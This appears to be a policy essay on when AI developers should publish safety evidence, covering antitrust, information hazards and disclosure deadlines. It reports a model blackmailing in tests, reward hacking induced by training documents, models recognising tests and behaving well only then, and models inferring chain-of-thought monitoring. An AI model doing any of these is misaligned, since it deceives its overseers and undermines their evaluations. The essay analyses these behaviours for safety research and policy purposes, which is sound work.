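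Stafford and Trager find that when the reward for winning is high, a leader and a laggard can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is almost level presumably has too good a chance of winning to drop out, while one far behind cannot compel the leader to bargain. The two can sometimes sustain a deal even if neither can perfectly observe whether the other is complying.

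The model gives only limited support to sharing safety methods, because it leaves out investment in safety and the discoveries shared in it are general technical advances. A method that made a laggard's systems safer but no more capable would do little to keep the laggard competitive, so it would not preserve the threat that the bargain depends on. Methods that improve both safety and capability would preserve that threat, but a leader has the best reasons to withhold those. The bargain also requires the laggard to give up some research, which antitrust law makes much harder for companies to promise than for states.

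### When safety knowledge makes rivals bolder

Sharing a safety method can also increase risk if the recipient uses the added safety margin to move faster. Suppose a rival can release a model carefully or quickly. A careful release earns $100 million and carries a 1% chance of an accident that would cost the rival $1 billion. A quick release earns $130 million and carries a 5% chance of the same accident. After subtracting expected accident losses, the careful release is worth $90 million and the quick one $80 million, so the rival chooses the careful release.

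| Effect of the shared method | Value of careful release | Value of quick release | Company's choice | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No method | $90 million | $80 million | Careful | 1% |
| Cuts both risks by half | $95 million | $105 million | Quick | 2.5% |
| Cuts both risks by 90% | $99 million | $125 million | Quick | 0.5% |

With these numbers, a method that halves the risk of any given release more than doubles the chance of an accident, because the company switches from careful releases to quick ones. Any method that removes between a quarter and four-fifths of the risk does harm for the same reason. A method that removes less than a quarter makes everyone safer because the company stays careful, and one that removes more than four-fifths also helps because a quick release is then safer than a careful one used to be.

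This is the most serious competitive argument for withholding, because it concerns public safety rather than the company's profits. But it holds only if the company pays for too little of the harm. If the company had to pay for $3 billion of damage instead of $1 billion, it would still prefer the careful release after a method halved the risk, and the chance of an accident would fall to 0.5%. Stronger liability may therefore be a better answer than secrecy.

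The argument also applies to the developer that invented the method, which may release its own models sooner because it has a new safeguard. A developer that withholds a method for this reason needs grounds for thinking it will be more restrained than its rivals. A clean test result could also speed up releases if it led competitors to conclude that they were falling behind.

### What antitrust law prevents

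Even companies that want to share safety evidence may worry about competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against collusion, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, without asking about their benefits. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

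Competition law is aimed at agreements between companies, so it gives a developer little excuse for not publishing. A company that decides on its own to publish a result or a method has not made an agreement with a competitor. Publishing also avoids the complaint that a few large companies are sharing something valuable only with each other.

Private sharing is legally less certain. Companies that exchange safety methods or test each other's unreleased models have to talk about products that compete. Felstead thinks most safety collaborations might survive a legal challenge, but that fear of one can still prevent them. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already on sale, which Felstead suggests may reflect this fear. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between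 competitors, leaving companies with less official advice. *The “Safety” Cartel*, written in July 2026, reports that the agencies had asked for comments on new guidelines but had not issued any.

An agreement to slow down is the hardest case. If the leading companies promised to stop developing a certain kind of model until they had made it safe, a court could treat the promise as a restriction of output, one of the main things the act forbids. A corporate version of Stafford and Trager's bargain, in which one company shares technology and another abandons a line of research, would face the same problem. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a law on joint research, guarantees review under the rule of reason and limits damages, but Felstead points out that it excludes agreements to restrict output.

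In March 2025 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an information-sharing agreement drafted by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all four belong. According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, they agreed to share information on threats, vulnerabilities and capability advances specific to the most advanced AI, including models' ability to act autonomously. Judging by its public description, the agreement seems to cover evidence of danger but not the methods for dealing with it, and companies have the strongest commercial reasons to keep those methods to themselves. It is also unclear how binding the agreement is.

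The companies have also used the Forum to protect their own products. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies shared information about attempts to copy their models by collecting the models' answers. Antitrust law evidently did not stop them. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division declined to comment on the arrangement but said his team monitored information-sharing in the industry. The companies shared a commercial interest in stopping the copying, but they often have no such shared interest when one of them has a better safety method than the others.

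### The dispute over a waiver

The question became public in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow development of the most advanced systems. He wanted the government to issue a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes the waiver as letting competing companies discuss joint limits on the pace of development, which goes well beyond sharing test results.

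OpenAI took a different view. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the companies needed no waiver for the safety talks OpenAI was already holding with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Those talks seem to have concerned cooperation on safety rather than a general slowdown, so the two companies' positions are easier to reconcile than they look.

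Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects statements from current and former officials, who mostly agreed that safety cooperation needed no antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", an attempt by large companies to keep out smaller ones. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that the law does not forbid legitimate work on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who then ran the division, offered a meeting to any laboratory with a concern. He also pointed to a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, according to which companies were unlikely to face antitrust problems for exchanging technical information about threats if they left out matters such as prices, output and strategy.

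That statement is a good model for sharing evidence about AI safety. Companies can exchange technical facts, such as a description of an attack, the prompts that expose a fault or the number of failures in a test, without discussing their business plans. A training method is more competitively sensitive if it reveals what a company will build next. Release dates and spending on new models are even more sensitive, but companies rarely need to discuss them to share a safety finding.

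Some also argue for more legal protection. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to define types of safety and security collaboration that they would not challenge. Two senators, Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, proposed a narrower exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. According to a report relayed by Asianet Newsable, legislators had added the proposal to the annual defence bill. Critics suspect the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, and *The “Safety” Cartel* warns that companies that jointly set safety thresholds can influence whether a competitor's model reaches the market.

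The legal risk is real. On September 18, 2026, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of the subscriptions. As evidence, the plaintiffs cited Amodei's essay, the other leaders' public replies, and a statement that senior employees of several laboratories signed in July. They did not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down.

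The suit is over an alleged slowdown, not the sharing of safety evidence, so it should not deter a company from publishing a method. It may still make lawyers nervous about private meetings between competitors. Guidance from the agencies would only partly reassure them, because it can persuade a court but does not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

The White House gave such meetings political support on September 29. Companies that signed its voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence agreed to meet regularly, establish safety standards, and adopt internal controls and audits, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). However, an informal accord cannot change the Sherman Act, and agreeing to meet does not commit the companies to share anything useful. The meetings could help spread safety methods if the companies agreed in advance what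 kinds of findings each would share.

The legal argument was still open in November. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether a joint decision to slow the release of new capabilities should count as ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection. A developer with a finished safety method does not have to wait for the answer, because it can publish the method without consulting its rivals. If it has good reasons to show the method only to them, it can ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which the department advises on how the law applies to a specific proposal.

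## Misuse and other harms from publication

A company may also withhold safety evidence because it thinks publication would hurt the public. Attackers may learn how to get around a safeguard, other companies may use a safety method to build more powerful systems, later models may learn to recognise a test, and readers may trust a model more than the evidence warrants. How serious each danger is depends largely on what the company publishes.

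| Harm | From the result | From the method | From the test materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers evade safeguards | Slight | Serious if the safeguard depends on secrecy | Serious if they include attacks that work |
| Capabilities advance faster | Slight | Often serious | Moderate, since a good test gives developers a target |
| Later models recognise the test | Slight | Moderate if it describes how people monitor models | Serious |
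| Readers trust the model too much | Serious | Moderate if the method fails on other models | None, since they help readers check the result |

A test result alone seldom helps an attacker. Someone who reads that a model showed no sabotage in 3,000 trials learns nothing about how to make it misbehave. Comparable results for several models might show which has the weakest safeguards, but a determined attacker could find that out by testing the models. The risk of misuse is therefore a poor reason for withholding a clean result, and a company that cites it should have to explain which part of the evidence is dangerous.

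### Information hazards

People in AI safety often call dangerous knowledge an "infohazard". The term comes from *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), which defines an *information hazard* as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, which may be all a skilled person needs to cause harm. An *attention hazard* comes from pointing out something already public that attackers might otherwise have overlooked.

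Test materials can be data hazards because attackers can directly use a list of prompts that defeat a safeguard. A result is at most an idea hazard or an attention hazard. If a company announces that it has solved reward hacking but doesn't explain how, its rivals still learn that a solution exists and may assign more people to finding it. Secrecy can draw attention too. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable, so attackers could learn where to look from a conspicuous redaction.

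The concept of an information hazard is broader than its use in AI safety suggests. Bostrom's list includes the risk that a competitor will obtain a company's intellectual property. A company could therefore truthfully call its safety method an information hazard when only its profits were at risk. The label doesn't justify withholding anything until the company says who would be harmed and how. Bostrom also notes that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing.

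### When attackers gain more than defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask when published AI research helps people who would misuse the technology more than it helps people who protect against misuse. Much depends on whether an adequate defence exists, because a warning does little good if nobody can act on it. It also matters whether attackers would discover the same thing independently, since secrecy would then mainly keep defenders ignorant.

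Publishing a description of results mainly helps people with enough skill to rebuild the work, whereas publishing code and data also helps people without that skill. Attackers can also use defensive knowledge. For example, a forger can use a program that detects fake images to check whether a fake would go undetected.

AI researchers have borrowed many of their ideas about publication from computer security, where disclosing a flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that this may not be true of AI. The maker of an ordinary program can usually send users a patch. But many misuses of AI exploit people and institutions instead of code, and a software patch can't make people better at spotting a convincing lie. Flaws in the models themselves can also be hard to fix. Retraining may make a jailbreak less reliable without stopping it, and a developer can't recall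 copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

The harm from publishing a flaw depends on how quickly and completely it can be fixed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that criminals exploit an unpublished flaw 20 times a month and a published one 200 times a month. If the flaw is in an ordinary program, publication might lead to a complete fix within a month, while the maker would otherwise take two years to find it. Publication then reduces the number of attacks from 480 to 200. If the flaw is in an AI model, and the fix takes six months and stops only half of the attacks, publication leads to 3,000 attacks over the same two years.

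Deciding whether to publish a safeguard is harder than deciding whether to publish a flaw, because describing a safeguard may help others build one but also help attackers defeat it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) accept in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that details of safeguards could help attackers, or misaligned models, evade them. But outsiders who know the details can also find weaknesses. David Rein, of the research organisation METR, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers found flaws in non-public versions of the filters that Anthropic and OpenAI use to block dangerous requests, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the filters.

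In those cases the companies got the benefit of scrutiny without publishing the details, so the danger of publishing a safeguard doesn't justify hiding it from everyone. It also doesn't justify hiding the safeguard's existence or how often it failed in tests. Security researchers have long distrusted defences that work only while nobody understands them, and a company with such a defence has a weaker claim to safety than its test results suggest.

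### The most optimistic company decides

A harmful method is more likely to become public if several companies know it, because any one of them can publish it. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the *unilateralist's curse* and show that it arises even if everyone wants only what is best for the world. Each company estimates the net benefit of publication with some error. If the true benefit is negative, most companies will probably see that and stay silent, but the one that most overestimates the benefit may publish anyway.

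In their model, each estimate equals the true value plus a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, a single company has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that publication would do good. With four companies whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one thinks so is about 50%.

Companies can compensate by publishing only when the estimated benefit exceeds some margin. If the true value of publishing is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, Bostrom and colleagues find that the best margin is 0.54 for two companies and 1 for four.

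| Margin that each of four companies requires | Chance that someone publishes a harmful method (true value −1) | Chance that someone publishes a beneficial method (true value +1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 9% | 94% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 50% |

Companies have commercial reasons to keep methods private, and these may already act as a margin of caution. If competition makes each company demand an expected public benefit of 1 before it publishes, raising that threshold to 2 to allow for the curse would cut the chance that a beneficial method becomes public from 94% to 50%. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge more generally that their advice would make things worse where a group is already biased against acting alone. The curse is therefore a stronger reason for caution among academics, who gain from publishing, than among companies that gain from secrecy.

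The curse can also work in reverse. If any member of a group can block an action, the most pessimistic member decides, and the group acts too rarely. Google DeepMind's researchers reportedly need approval from several colleagues to publish, which could have this effect. If four reviewers could each veto a paper with a true value of +1, and their errors were independent, they would block it about half the time. A majority vote would make a group less likely to publish papers it shouldn't or block papers it should publish.

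Voting is harder between companies, because a company can't ask its rivals whether to publish a secret method without revealing that it has one. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that someone in this position should imagine the vote and publish only if most of the others would probably agree. They admit, however, that history may not support such deference. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this admission to argue that acting alone has usually been beneficial. But successful dissidents may be more memorable than reckless ones. Ellsberg's case is also closer to publishing an embarrassing test result than to publishing a dangerous technique.

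None of this affects the clean run of 3,000 trials. Only one company has the result, which concerns its own model, so the decision to publish cannot fall to the most optimistic of several holders. The curse matters for methods that several companies have discovered and for test materials they share.

### The dispute over human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known case of a safety method that may have increased danger, because its commercial success helped pay for more powerful systems. *On closed-door AI safety research* treats it as a grey area, citing a 2023 review by Paul Christiano, one of the technique's developers, on how hard its effects are to assess.

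Critics can point to what Bostrom calls a *development hazard*, in which progress in a field creates capabilities with bad consequences, whoever gets them first. Once many companies knew how to turn a language model into a helpful assistant, they could all sell one, and competition between them left less time to solve harder safety problems. Defenders can reply that companies would have sold language models anyway, and that models trained without human feedback would have been harder to control.

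A central question in the dispute is how much the method changed the timing of AI progress. If, for example, publication brought dangerous systems forward by six months, and each year of preparation lowers the risk of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point, then publication added half a percentage point of risk. To be worth publishing, the method would have needed to reduce risk by more than that. Nobody knows how much publication sped up progress, or how much an extra year of preparation lowers the risk, well enough to settle the question.

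Defenders of publication often add that others would soon have discovered the method anyway, but this doesn't show that publishing was right, because it reduces the benefit of publication as well as the harm. If rivals would have found the method three months later, publication could have brought the dangerous systems forward by only about three months, and it would have given those rivals safer training only three months early.

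Companies can measure some of these effects before they publish a newer method. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) did so for a method that adds stories and articles about well-behaved AI systems to a model's training text. Models trained this way scored an average of 2 to 4 percentage points lower on seven tests of general ability. This is some evidence that publishing the method would not speed up capabilities. It isn't conclusive, because tests of mathematics or factual knowledge might not detect whether a method makes models easier to sell, which is how human feedback had much of its effect.

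### When tests enter the training data

Developers take much of their training text from the internet, so a test published there may end up in the next model's training data. That model may then answer the questions from memory, and it may also recognise the test and behave well only during it.

Publication may have made the blackmail test that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 less informative. Silicon Canals (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed in under 1% of trials, but that later models may have seen descriptions of the test in training. Their good behaviour could come from better training, recognising a famous scenario, or both.

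Repeating a contaminated test can provide only limited evidence that a model is safe. If an unsafe model has a 50% chance of recognising the scenario and behaving well throughout, a clean result favours "safe" over "unsafe" by a factor of at most two, even after a million trials. A clean result on a new scenario that the model could not have read about would be much better evidence.

Most of this risk comes from publishing the scenario itself. If a report gives only the share of trials in which a model blackmailed someone, later models have much less to recognise. A developer could publish the result, a general description and a few sample scenarios, and keep the rest for future tests. It could also filter the published tests out of its own training data, although other developers might not do the same.

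Descriptions of monitoring can have a similar effect. Tice and colleagues suggest that detailed discussions of how people monitor a model's chain of thought could help the model infer when someone is reading its reasoning. Publishing safeguard methods therefore carries some risk of contamination, as publishing tests does.

### Whether models imitate what they read about AI

Publication might also change how models behave outside tests. *On closed-door AI safety research* attributes the term *self-fulfilling misalignment* to Alex Turner, who worries that training a model on claims that AI systems behave badly will make it more likely to behave badly. The forum post *consider keeping your threat models private* concludes that publishing a description of how an AI system might cause harm could make that harm more likely.

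The post relied on an experiment at Anthropic that the researchers described as preliminary. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's supposed tendency to cheat on its training tasks but contained no examples of cheating. The models then cheated more or less often, depending on the documents.

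In a larger test, Tice and colleagues compared four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model trained on ordinary web text, and another on text from which the researchers had filtered most discussion of AI. The other two trained on ordinary text with about 1% synthetic documents added, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

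The researchers then gave each model thousands of questions, each describing a scenario with two possible actions. The bad action would help an AI system gain power, avoid shutdown or otherwise pursue its own goals. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, but not those in another 1,503.

| Training text | Bad choices on questions with matching documents | Bad choices on other questions |
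|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly affected the models' answers, but the experiment gives little support for withholding safety research. The documents about bad behaviour raised the rate of bad choices by only 6 points, and only on questions they matched. The researchers also added far more of these documents than any company publishes, the equivalent of more than 500,000 papers of 10,000 tokens each. A single paper of that length would make up one part in 50 million of the main training text.

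Filtering had a larger effect, but the filter removed about 9% of the main training text, including science fiction and ordinary discussion of AI. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement, if any, came from removing safety research.

All four models then received the same additional training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. Afterwards, the model trained on text about bad behaviour made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. The benefit of the good examples lasted better than the harm from the bad ones. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. However, some versions that were given text about bad behaviour only near the end of their initial training did stay worse.

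The models were small, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting over many hours with real tools. Tice and colleagues also couldn't afford to train several models of each kind, so chance variation between training runs could partly explain a difference of 6 points. They did not try the more elaborate training that leading companies now use.

Even so, a report that a model behaved well in 3,000 trials resembles the documents that improved behaviour more than those that worsened it. One report would be far too small to have a measurable effect either way, so concern about self-fulfilling misalignment is a poor reason to withhold it.

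There is some evidence that particular papers can influence models. The blog post *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) quotes Anthropic researchers who saw signs in some tests that earlier papers on AI misalignment had affected a model's behaviour. A famous paper may appear in the training data many times, in copies, summaries and arguments about it. The effect may be strongest in tests that resemble the paper. If so, it is partly another form of contamination.

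Anthropic has offered a similar explanation for the blackmail itself. *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (Leistner, 2026) reports that the company blames fiction on the internet. But Anthropic's statement, as quoted by The Next Web (2026), begins "We believe", and Silicon Canals now describes the explanation as the researchers' preferred hypothesis. If this explanation is right, novels and films matter more than research papers, and withholding safety evidence would help little.

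### False reassurance

A clean result can do harm if readers rely on it too much. A model that sabotages one research task in 2,000 has a 22% chance of completing a test of 3,000 trials without a failure. A customer who uses it for 100,000 tasks can expect 50 acts of sabotage. If the customer's staff review every task and catch 90% of the sabotage in the tasks they review, they miss about 5 acts. If they read about the clean result and decide to review only half of the tasks, they miss about 28, more than five times as many, even though the published result is true.

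Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so it includes the customer's reaction to an accurate report of "0 in 3,000" but not a company's false claim that its model never sabotages anything. For some hazards that come from partial information, Bostrom suggests providing more information instead of less. In the same paragraph as the result, the developer could say that 0 in 3,000 is compatible with up to 100 acts of sabotage in 100,000 tasks, even if the model behaves in real use as it did in the test.

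Press coverage can overstate results even when a developer reports them carefully. On October 3, 2026, Silicon Canals corrected an article that had overstated the significance of the later Claude models' clean results on the blackmail test and had presented science fiction as a proven cause. A developer can't prevent every misreading, but it can put the most important limits in the headline result, where journalists are less likely to miss them.

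Evidence for a method can mislead other companies in the same way. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to stop models that learn to cheat in training from becoming misaligned in other ways. The researchers first trained a model on synthetic documents saying that such cheating was compatible with good behaviour. The model then expressed this belief much more often, even when the researchers argued with it, but training on the documents did not prevent the wider misalignment. Giving the model instructions during training that presented the cheating as acceptable did keep misalignment close to the level of models that never cheated.

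If a company had published only the interviews with its model, others might have adopted a safeguard that didn't work. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites an earlier study that was also encouraging, in which similar documents eliminated the misalignment. The two findings may differ because of the models, the documents or how the researchers taught the models to cheat. A company considering the method needs to see both findings, so in this case withholding the failure would be more dangerous than publishing it.

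A company can justify a short delay when its findings are preliminary. If a result is surprisingly good, the company may reasonably spend two weeks checking whether its graders missed something, just as it might check an alarming result before publishing it. It should be able to say what it is checking and when it expects to finish. There is always a risk that readers will misunderstand a result, so that risk can't justify withholding the result indefinitely.

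## What responsible disclosure in security research implies

For decades, security researchers have had to decide when to publish knowledge that could protect people or help attackers. Their usual answer is *coordinated disclosure*, also called responsible disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker first and tells the public once there is a fix or a deadline has passed. This practice is a good model for an AI developer that learns how to repair a weakness in its rivals' systems, but a poor one for clean test results, which reveal no flaw to fix.

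### From private report to publication

In a typical case, the person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the product's maker, in enough detail for the maker to reproduce it. The maker confirms the flaw and releases a fix to users. The finder then publishes the technical details so others can check the fix and look for similar flaws elsewhere. Many finders set a deadline at the start, because otherwise a maker could prevent publication by doing nothing.

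When a maker never replies, the finder can ask for help from a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the centre checks the report, decides whether to take it on and tries to contact the maker. It begins planning for publication 45 days after its first attempt, so a maker can't delay this by ignoring its messages.

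Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between two older positions. Supporters of secrecy wanted to publish nothing about a flaw until the maker had a patch, since the details would help attackers. Supporters of *full disclosure* wanted to publish everything at once, because makers often ignored private reports and attackers might already know about the flaw.

In October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) told readers of Bugtraq, a mailing list on security flaws, that it would publish every flaw 45 days after receiving the report, whether or not a patch existed. Some critics thought this was still too slow. Government Technology quoted Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, who objected that waiting 45 days for a fix "plays into the hands of the bad guys", since they don't need that long. But he also thought CERT/CC would face criticism whatever it did.

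The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 gives product makers guidance on receiving reports of flaws and publishing advisories about them, but doesn't set a universal deadline. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets deadlines for reporting flaws that attackers are already exploiting. From September 11, 2026, it requires manufacturers to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning about such a flaw, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. These reports to the authorities don't replace publication.

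### Current deadlines

CERT/CC still uses the 45-day limit, but its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows it to publish earlier or later if attackers are already using the flaw, if the threat is especially serious or trivial, or if fixing the flaw requires changing an established standard.

Project Zero, a Google team that searches for flaws in widely used products, has the best-known disclosure deadline. From 2021 it gave makers 90 days to release a patch and users another 30 days to install it. In November 2026, *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced that the team would publish details 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not the maker had fixed it. The deadline will drop to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

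The new rule rewards makers for releasing patches quickly. Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, which described the old rule, gave the example of a maker that released a patch on day 47. The details became public on day 77, so users had 30 days to install the patch. Under the new rule, the details become public on day 90, so users have 43 days. If the maker takes until day 83, users have only 7 days, compared with 30 under the old rule.

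AI developers also need such policies, because their models now find flaws in other people's software. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced shorter deadlines for reports made from January 2027 onward. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) set no deadline by default, but the company reserved the right to publish when, for example, it judged that the public interest required it.

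| Organisation | Deadline after the report | Wait after a patch |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days, with or without a patch | No fixed period |
| Project Zero | 90 days, then 60 from February 2, 2027 and 30 from January 3, 2028, with or without a patch | None |
| Anthropic, until the end of 2026 | 90 days | 45 days before full technical details |
| Anthropic, from January 1, 2027 | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others | 30 days before full technical details |
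| OpenAI, 2025 policy | None by default | No fixed period |

Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about delaying publication of a flaw's full details after a patch is released. Anthropic wants to give users time to install the patch first. Silvanovich, of Project Zero, argues that attackers can now work out the flaw almost immediately from the patch itself, so the delay creates a false sense of secrecy.

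### Whether deadlines speed up fixes

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) used records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus to measure how publishing a security flaw affects how quickly it is patched. The study found that publication made the software's vendor 137% more likely to patch the flaw, and that immediate publication brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. A later version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, appeared in *Information Systems Research* in 2010.

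A faster patch doesn't necessarily make users safer. Suppose a maker would take 60 days to patch a secret flaw and 31 days to patch a published one. Immediate publication brings the patch 29 days sooner, but every attacker can read about the flaw during the 31 days before it. Whether users benefit depends on how many attackers would have found the flaw on their own during the 60 days of secrecy.

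The data are also old. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog that examined the data, dates them to 2001–2003, when companies distributed patches very differently. Finders may also have been more likely to publish flaws that were easy to fix, which would make publication look more effective than it was. The size of the effect is therefore a poor guide to what a deadline would achieve in AI today, though the data are reasonable evidence that makers respond to public pressure.

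Arora and colleagues also found that makers responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. They suggest that CERT/CC may have had better lines of communication with makers, and that makers may have valued its analysis. As with the Davis-Besse warning, the response to a report may depend on who vouches for it.

A deadline can work even if the finder never has to publish an unfixed flaw, because the maker acts to avoid publication. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) model a public body that sets the length of the protected period and a maker that responds to it. The length of the period affects both the speed and the quality of the patch. Without a limit, the maker may take longer than is best for its users, because it bears only part of the harm from attacks on them.

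Project Zero's record is consistent with this. In January 2020, Security Magazine covered the team's announcement that makers were meeting its 90-day deadline for 97.7% of the flaws it reported. However, there was no comparison group of makers that received the same reports without a deadline. Many would presumably have fixed serious flaws within 90 days anyway, especially when the report came from Google.

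New disclosure rules have not always led makers to release patches faster. In 2020 Project Zero tried holding back details for the full 90 days even if a patch came out early. It hoped that makers would release patches sooner to give users more time to install them. Tim Willis, a member of the team, wrote in 2021 that it had seen no significant shift in how long makers took. The 2026 rule offers the same reward for an early patch, so only the shorter deadline that will follow is new.

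### What changes when AI finds the flaws

Long deadlines make sense if the finder is probably the only person who knows about the flaw. AI has weakened that assumption. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how the security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a serious flaw in an online shop and learned that ten people had reported it in the previous six weeks. In another case, a researcher agreed a five-day embargo with Linux distributors. Others who had independently found the same class of flaw broke the embargo within hours, before any distributor had a patch ready.

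Anand chose these cases to support his argument, but larger organisations describe the same trend. Google's *Expanding Transparency* states that the company now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports of flaws as in 2023. Part of that increase could come from people submitting more reports of every kind. Anthropic also sees a rising rate of rediscovery and says models can now help write fixes.

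The effect on the best deadline can be large. Suppose a maker always uses all the time it gets, and fails to patch 5% of flaws within 90 days and 15% within 30 days. The table shows the chance that attackers know about a flaw before there is a patch, either because they found it themselves or because the deadline passed and the finder published it.

| Monthly chance that attackers find the flaw | With a 90-day deadline | With a 30-day deadline |
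|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11% | 17% |
| 30% | 67% | 41% |

With these invented numbers, the shorter deadline is safer if the monthly chance of discovery is above about 5.4%. The calculation assumes that a flaw is as dangerous when one attacker quietly finds it as when publication reveals it to every attacker. Allowing for the difference would favour the longer deadline.

A shorter deadline also doesn't give maintainers more time to write patches. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects by November 2, 2026, and knew of patches for 629 of them, or about 12%. Many of those reports may have been recent, and some maintainers may have fixed flaws without telling the company. But Anthropic had not published some high-severity and critical reports that had passed the 90-day deadline, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. Maintainers have less reason to hurry if they expect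 the finder not to enforce a deadline.

ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the researcher Marcus Hutchins, who predicts that software maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up". The makers that Project Zero consulted worried that a harsh deadline could lead them to fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more dangerous ones reported by others, and that makers who knew they couldn't meet it might stop trying. Project Zero is therefore phasing in the shorter deadlines over more than a year.

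In June 2025, OpenAI drew a different conclusion from AI's growing ability to find flaws. It expected its models to find more flaws, and more complex ones, which makers might need longer to fix. The evidence that several people were finding the same flaws was weaker then. A complex fix is still a good reason for an extension in a particular case, but it doesn't make the flaw harder for attackers to find.

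### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should cause no trouble if the enemy obtained it. *Kerckhoffs's principle* is the general rule that a system should remain secure even if attackers know everything about its design except the key. An army can quickly change a stolen key, but replacing the whole cipher is slow and expensive.

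Under the principle, designers must assume that attackers already have the design, but nobody is obliged to publish it. An AI developer can therefore keep the details of a safeguard private and still follow the principle, if it tests the safeguard against people who know how it works.

Suppose a filter blocks 99.9% of dangerous requests from attackers who know nothing about it, and 90% from attackers who have studied its design. Out of 10,000 attempts, 10 succeed in the first case and 1,000 in the second. A developer that reported only the first figure would not be telling customers how much of that protection depends on keeping the design secret. Publishing both figures would show customers how much protection they would lose if the design leaked, and would give attackers little help.

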